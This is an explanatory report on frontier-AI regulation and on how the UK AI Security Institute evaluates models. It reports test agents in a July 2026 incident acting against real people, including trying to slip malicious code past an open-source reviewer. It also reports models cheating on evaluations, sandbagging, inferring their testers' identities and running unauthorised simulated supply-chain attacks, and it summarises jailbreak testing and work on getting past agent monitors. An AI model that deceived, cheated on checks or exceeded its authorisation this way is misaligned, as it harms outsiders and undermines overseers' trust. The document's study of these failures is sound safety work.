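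EU officials could count the sparse model from the table, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, as frontier only by designating it or by showing directly that it has high-impact capabilities. Both routes require evidence, much of which will exist only after release. An open-weight model might be designated after thousands of people had downloaded it. Designation would still bind the provider, but it would not affect the copies already downloaded.

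The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission uses a figure one hundred times lower, 10^23 FLOP, to help identify ordinary general-purpose models.

### The American threshold

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that level, including planned ones, and to report how they protected the resulting models and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024, Belfield described 10^26 as larger than any training run yet carried out, so no model had reached the threshold when the order took effect.

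The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This covered the narrow scientific models that most definitions of frontier AI miss. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the later state laws did not restore the biological threshold. They cover only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

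California kept the general threshold and added a test of company size. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from avoiding these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

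New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original bill also covered distilled models if their compute costs exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and it can pass on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition and has no separate rule for distillation. This made New York's law consistent with California's but removed one of the few provisions aimed at distilled models.

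Illinois used the same two tests in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in practice created a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate in all of them.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
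| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; models the Commission designates | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Applies to new models since August 2025; to models already on the market by then from August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of foundation models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework, report on risks from internal use | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
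| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay towards the cost of oversight | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
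| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations; models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23 | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in effect. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

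The state laws may face federal opposition. A presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What the state laws do with capability

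The state laws cover companies based on compute and revenue. Capability matters later, when a large developer writes its safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does if so. The state requires the company to set these capability thresholds itself, publish them and follow its own framework.

All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. The developer's model must contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so in one of three ways:

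- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Unlike the other two, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

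A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. However, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have little reason to fear breaking these rules. Those penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

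Officials in these states also cannot designate a model that falls below the threshold. If a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations turned out to be unusually good at cyber attacks, California could only encourage its developer to report incidents under this law. The legislature would have to change the definition to cover the model. The EU law is more flexible in this respect, as is the newer American federal category of "covered frontier model", which depends on an official designation.

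### How thresholds erode

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* every year. The time until it has fallen tenfold is:

t = log 10 / log g

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold a year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved roughly every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, so a sixfold improvement a year would be slightly faster than the fast end of their range. They measured general performance at predicting text, and the compute needed for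 particular dangerous skills could fall faster or more slowly.

For the state laws, the problem arises well before the tenfold point. At the threefold rate, a capability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26 a year later. After that, a new developer could reproduce it without becoming a frontier developer.

As training budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold also covers more models that are not at the frontier. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 is possible by 2030. If developers got that far, a threshold of 10^26 would be one two-thousandth of a frontier training run, and many ordinary models would exceed it. GPT-4 is still above the EU threshold, although newer models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. A fixed threshold can therefore cover old models that no longer matter much while missing important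 new ones that were trained efficiently.

Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they continue to affect only a few frontier systems. Raising them makes sense if the aim is to study the newest systems. It would not suit Anderljung and colleagues, who want models to stay covered once testers know that the models' level of ability is dangerous.

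California has not fully resolved which systems its law should cover. Its legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this might require another law. Yet the yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier, and it produces only recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027.

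### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Erosion matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber capability. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

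The researchers used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for a specialist with more than ten years' experience, though only eight were that hard. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

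The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in cyber ability even when it came out. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which evidently lagged by more than seven months on this test.

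AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and may have slightly underestimated them. The results cover only cyber ability, and a lag in biology or persuasion could be quite different.

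The result is also limited because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The study doesn't show how long open-weight developers would take to match those advances. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed well below the newest closed models. That comparison doesn't give the lag in months, but it suggests that the spring advances were harder to match.

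AISI did not measure how much compute went into any of these models, so the study does not show that they fell below a legal threshold. But a lag of four to seven months is shorter than the year between California's reviews, which leaves lawmakers little time. The price of using the models had also dropped. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

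### Compute as a first filter

Despite these weaknesses, a developer can estimate compute from its budget and chip order before training starts, whereas it can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. Belfield acknowledges that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then somebody may have stolen the model.

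The compute used in a frontier training run is also hard to hide, because the run occupies a large part of a company's chips for months, uses as much electricity as a town or more, and depends on a supply chain with few manufacturers. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate than a compute total. If a legal duty began at a certain score, a developer whose model was near that score would have a reason to test it less thoroughly or to train it to do badly on the test.

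Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, sensibly conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what their developers have to do. Used this way, a threshold that is somewhat too low does limited damage, because the developer of a harmless model submits a notification, runs some tests and perhaps obtains an exemption.

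A threshold that is too high does more damage than one that is too low, because nobody has to examine the models it misses. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to predict which models will be dangerous. Her argument is a stronger objection to the state laws than to the EU's, because the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed, while New York and Illinois copied California's number without any such fallback.

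### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that the law instead identify frontier companies by a characteristic of the business, such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Regulators would then look at how each company manages risk across all its work, whichever model is involved.

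Part of the case against model thresholds is that they fit current development poorly. A company may produce dozens of versions from one base model, improve them through reinforcement learning and give them more computing power when they run. Deciding which version crossed the threshold, and when, becomes a technical argument with little bearing on safety. Many of the risks also arise inside the company before release, so a rule that takes effect at release does not address them. For example, thieves can steal an unreleased model, or a model can do damage while employees use it internally.

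Research spending is a better sign of a frontier developer than the revenue test in the state laws. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product to sell. A company like that could spend enough to train a frontier model and still have almost no revenue. Research spending is harder to check than revenue, though, because revenue appears in ordinary accounts, while a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

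Any size test will miss a small developer with a dangerous model. DeepSeek's V3 shows that a single training run need not look expensive. A size test could also miss a group that buys little computing power and builds on published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the most dangerous abilities appear first in a few very large companies. It offers little protection once those abilities spread, and AISI's measurements suggest that in cyber security the spread takes months.

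Whether a rule should apply to companies or to models also depends on the duty it imposes. Protection for whistleblowers, security against theft and oversight of internal use concern the whole company, so it would be strange for them to begin only when one training run passes a threshold. SB 53 partly takes this approach by requiring large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. A duty to test before release, however, needs a rule about models. A company that spends billions on research also releases small translation and speech models, and an evaluator with a few weeks and limited staff has to know which models to examine.

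## How does an institute test a frontier model, and what do the results show?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Six days later AISI published its findings on the model's hacking ability. According to The Indian Express, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and security experts cited its findings widely.

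### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when the developer gives an institute access to the model, usually before release and under a voluntary agreement. AISI's staff can do more with the model than a customer can, because the developer allows them to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. But they do not learn how the developer trained the model, so they have to find its abilities by testing it.

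The staff then choose which threat to test for. AISI concentrates on cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's warning made cyber attacks the obvious place to start.

Next they need tasks with a clear result. Many of the short cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of data in a computer system and the model has to break in and read it. The tester only has to check whether the model returned the right data, not judge how good the attack was. Longer tasks take place on a cyber range, a simulated network. On AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it. AISI later used this range to compare open-weight models.

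Testers must also get the best performance they can out of the model, a process they call elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a program that runs its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Better tools of this kind consistently raised models' scores on AISI's cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

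Most tests limit the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and models also do better when that limit is higher. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the limit changed how capable models appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to advance. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which AISI warned that developers and policymakers who rely on tests with lower token limits may underestimate a model.

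Scoring is simple when the task is to find a hidden piece of data. On a cyber range, testers count how many steps the model completed. Written answers need an expert or a second language model to grade them, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed statistical methods to check how reliable these automatic graders are. Staff also read transcripts, the records of what the model did, because a model can reach the right answer in the wrong way. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

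The AI Security Institute (AISI) sends its findings to the developer, which may change the model or its filters and let the testers try again. AISI also works with British national security agencies and keeps much of its research private. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models but had written about far fewer in detail.

### What Inspect does

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a software framework that it made open-source in spring 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model works on them, for example by asking for a single reply or by letting it use tools over many steps. The scorer compares the outcome with the target.

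To compare two models on 100 biology questions, a researcher writes the dataset and scorer once, runs the test on the first model, then changes the model name and runs it again, so both models get the same instructions and marking. For agent tasks, Inspect can also start a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run commands without affecting the tester's other systems. Inspect logs every message and action so that somebody else can check the score later.

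AISI has added several tools around this core. Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and Inspect Scout helps staff search transcripts. Another tool, optstop, determines how many times to repeat each task and stops once the estimate is precise enough, which saves money on long agent tasks. In June 2026 AISI published an engineering playbook that it says other organisations can use as a plan for their own evaluation platform.

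Open software makes tests easier to repeat, but a public question set loses its value once developers train models on it. A model may then do well because it has seen the answers, so testers keep some sets private.

### Questions and studies with people

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from October 2026, is one such private test. Scale AI developed it with the American centre, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its design. Experts wrote questions about processes that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use. Many of these questions also have good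 uses, so not every answer is a failure of the safeguards.

Uplift studies go further than question sets by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

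AISI's largest published studies with human participants concern persuasion. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a study in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants, which AISI counts among its main results of that year. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, then rated the statement again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring the message to the individual had smaller effects. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

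This leaves open how a chatbot compares with a skilled person. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford published in June. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence than a rating because it costs the participant money. Neither study shows how many people would listen to a political chatbot outside an experiment, which may matter as much in an election campaign as how persuasive the chatbot is.

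### The cyber results

Models have improved faster at hacking than at almost anything else AISI measures. They completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. No model had completed any expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

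Multi-step attacks were harder. In December 2025 AISI found that frontier models still struggled with realistic challenges that required them to succeed at several stages in a row. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

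In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports the results, including those on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

| Model | Range | Completed runs | 95% Wilson interval |
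|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |

It is tempting to conclude that the model became twice as good in a month, but ten runs are too few for that. The last column gives the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, the limits of the Wilson interval are:

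(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60%. The interval for 6 of 10 is about 31 to 83%, so the two overlap widely.

Two versions can really differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the results directly. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, given nine successes in twenty runs. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. These runs alone do not establish an improvement, although the first success on Cooling Tower makes one more plausible.

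One genuine success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can complete the attack. The other nine runs help to estimate how often it succeeds, which matters less to an attacker who can try again.

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

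Both models completed almost all of the longest tasks in the set, and AISI expects that it could no longer calculate a reliable horizon without the token limit. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not know whether the jump in spring 2026 was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers often turn a model's filters off to measure its capabilities, but they leave them on to test its safeguards. The Indian Express describes four AISI specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used software to send it thousands of questions, and it eventually gave detailed instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

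No tested system has resisted every attack, so the time an attack takes is a useful measure. Specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes as roughly a 40-fold improvement. That would deter a casual user, but probably not a well-funded group. The gain may also be temporary. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of skilled labour may no longer be necessary.

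In a larger exercise with 22 anonymised models, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or get the models to do something prohibited, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. That is a success rate of about 3.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 20 attempts. Real attempts differ in skill and are not independent, but the example shows why testers care more about persistent attackers than about the average refusal rate.

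Anthropic made a related criticism of the industry's tests in November 2026. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the company argued refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. A model may refuse a direct request and then comply over a longer conversation.

Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though its effects did not necessarily persist after fine-tuning.

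### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests affected people outside the institute. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, staff ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

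In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandbox.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. General security monitoring had raised the alarm, because nobody had set up live monitoring for this evaluation.

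Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete a difficult task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the intended limits. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because an agent sometimes did the same thing even when it had everything it needed. AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do online. The law news service Out-Law reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the internet access and the disabled filters.

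AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the most active agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the website it was using was probably real, but it seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the exercise. The answer affects how to interpret the agent's motives, but the reviewer would have faced the same code either way.

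The figures are also weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is than they seem. Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, so a confidence interval like the ones above would be misleading.

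AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most evaluation work after making three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what agents can reach.
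- New monitoring watches evaluations as they run and can block actions outside the task.
- Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and they check that each task is solvable in the intended way.

Because these changes restrict internet access, a model may score lower than it would in the hands of a real attacker, who can use the whole internet. AISI says it wants to preserve realism, but comparing scores from before and after the changes will require care.

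Other testers have had similar problems. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations built by an outside partner, where Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused outside cyber tests for several weeks, then resumed them with a filter that can stop an agent from probing its test environment. British ministers announced in October that AISI would help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. They also plan to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

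The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since studied the same type of behaviour without exposing outsiders to it, by testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in a full simulation with the cyber filters off. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which go through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

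The strength of the evidence for that difference depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs per model, for instance, the percentages would correspond to 14 and 3 runs, and the Wilson intervals would be about 18 to 43% and 2 to 17%, which do not overlap. The rates apply to this simulation with the filters off, so they do not estimate how often the public version would attack anyone.

### What a result cannot show

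*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on a model's ability. A tester with better tools, a larger budget or more time might have found greater ability, which is one reason AISI does not certify models as safe.

Even the lower bound holds only if the success is genuine. A model asked to break into a server might instead find the answer in a file the testers left there by mistake. Its score would go up even though it hadn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that every frontier model AISI tested for cheating did cheat. Unless staff check the transcripts, cheating can make a model look more capable than it is.

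A model may also perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. One team set up models to sandbag, and another team tried to identify them.

Sandbagging is a greater concern if models can recognise a test. In an experiment that the AI Security Institute published in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though the institute had taken steps to hide this information. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model will mistake a test for ordinary use, although the agent's discovery does not mean that it changed its behaviour.

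Time also limits testing. Outside evaluators usually have only a short period before release, and the developer may still be changing the model or its filters, so the version AISI tests may be slightly different from the one the public gets. In some cases there is no test at all. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October it was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

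Nobody has agreed on a pass mark for these tests. AISI can report that a model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, but there is no general standard for deciding whether 1 in 10 would have been acceptable. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois leave developers to set such thresholds.

### Whether findings change models

The best-documented effects are on safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) describes AISI's tests of the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters.

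Anthropic gave a similar account in the same month, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's detection systems missed, and the company restructured its safeguards to address similar attacks as well as that one. Both accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing responsive, and the American institute also took part in the work. But the accounts are specific enough to show that testers found problems the developers had missed.

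Evidence that AISI has stopped or delayed a release is much weaker. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that AISI's work helps companies account for risk in deployment decisions, but the claim is general and the government funds the institute. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is weak evidence of AISI's influence, because the company announced the restriction before AISI published its results and cited its own concerns. AISI may have influenced other releases in private, but outsiders cannot check.

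Even a test that persuades a developer to delay a release may come too late. The July incident happened during testing, before any question of releasing the system in that form. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), published on 12 October, warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

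AISI has begun some work at this earlier stage. One of its teams attacks the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their internal AI agents, to see whether an agent could get past them. The October guidance sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. AISI hopes that best practice developed with companies and other governments could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements, so for now developers can decide which practices to adopt.

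## How does the British institute work without legal powers?

AISI has no legal right to see a model before release. It offers developers skilled testers and a link to British security agencies, and the largest developers have usually given it early access in return. The arrangement lasted almost three years before breaking down in September 2026, apparently because the American government wanted its own agencies to test new American models first.

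### AISI's place in government

Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up the department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments, according to the UK government's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 30 November, is out of date and still lists the old department as AISI's parent.

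The fact sheet assigns AISI only to the Cabinet Office, so that is the safer answer, although some descriptions place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Burnham created that office at the same time to house No. 10 and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him and his ministers. The fact sheet also places a new AI Taskforce there, which handles the government's overall AI strategy, including growth and public services. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI.

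AISI is a directorate within a government department, not a separate public body, so ministers can change its remit without passing a law. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, speaks for it in government, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are its directors. Jade Leung, who helped set it up, was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the same time. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair.

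In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of the parliamentary committee complains to de Zoete that a request for a meeting in July went unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI then offered a date when members were away. The committee could object in writing, but no statute sets out what AISI must report to it.

### Money and staff

News reports often give a total for AISI's funding without the period it covers. The £100 million that ministers announced in April 2023 was initial funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose work went well beyond safety. AISI's website has since listed its funding as £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million in its budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The report does not give the number of years this total covers. Spread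 over three years, it would add £40 million a year.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions a larger figure, £500 million, in the same budget, but this also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The £120 million is probably part of it, so adding the two could count it twice. Even on the smaller figures, AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

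Most of AISI's value lies in its staff, more than 100 of whom are technical. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top specialists into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Early access to unreleased models presumably helps attract them. If AISI lost that access for a long time, it could therefore lose some of the people who make developers want to work with it.

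### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would deal with those issues through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded work on reducing discrimination by AI systems.

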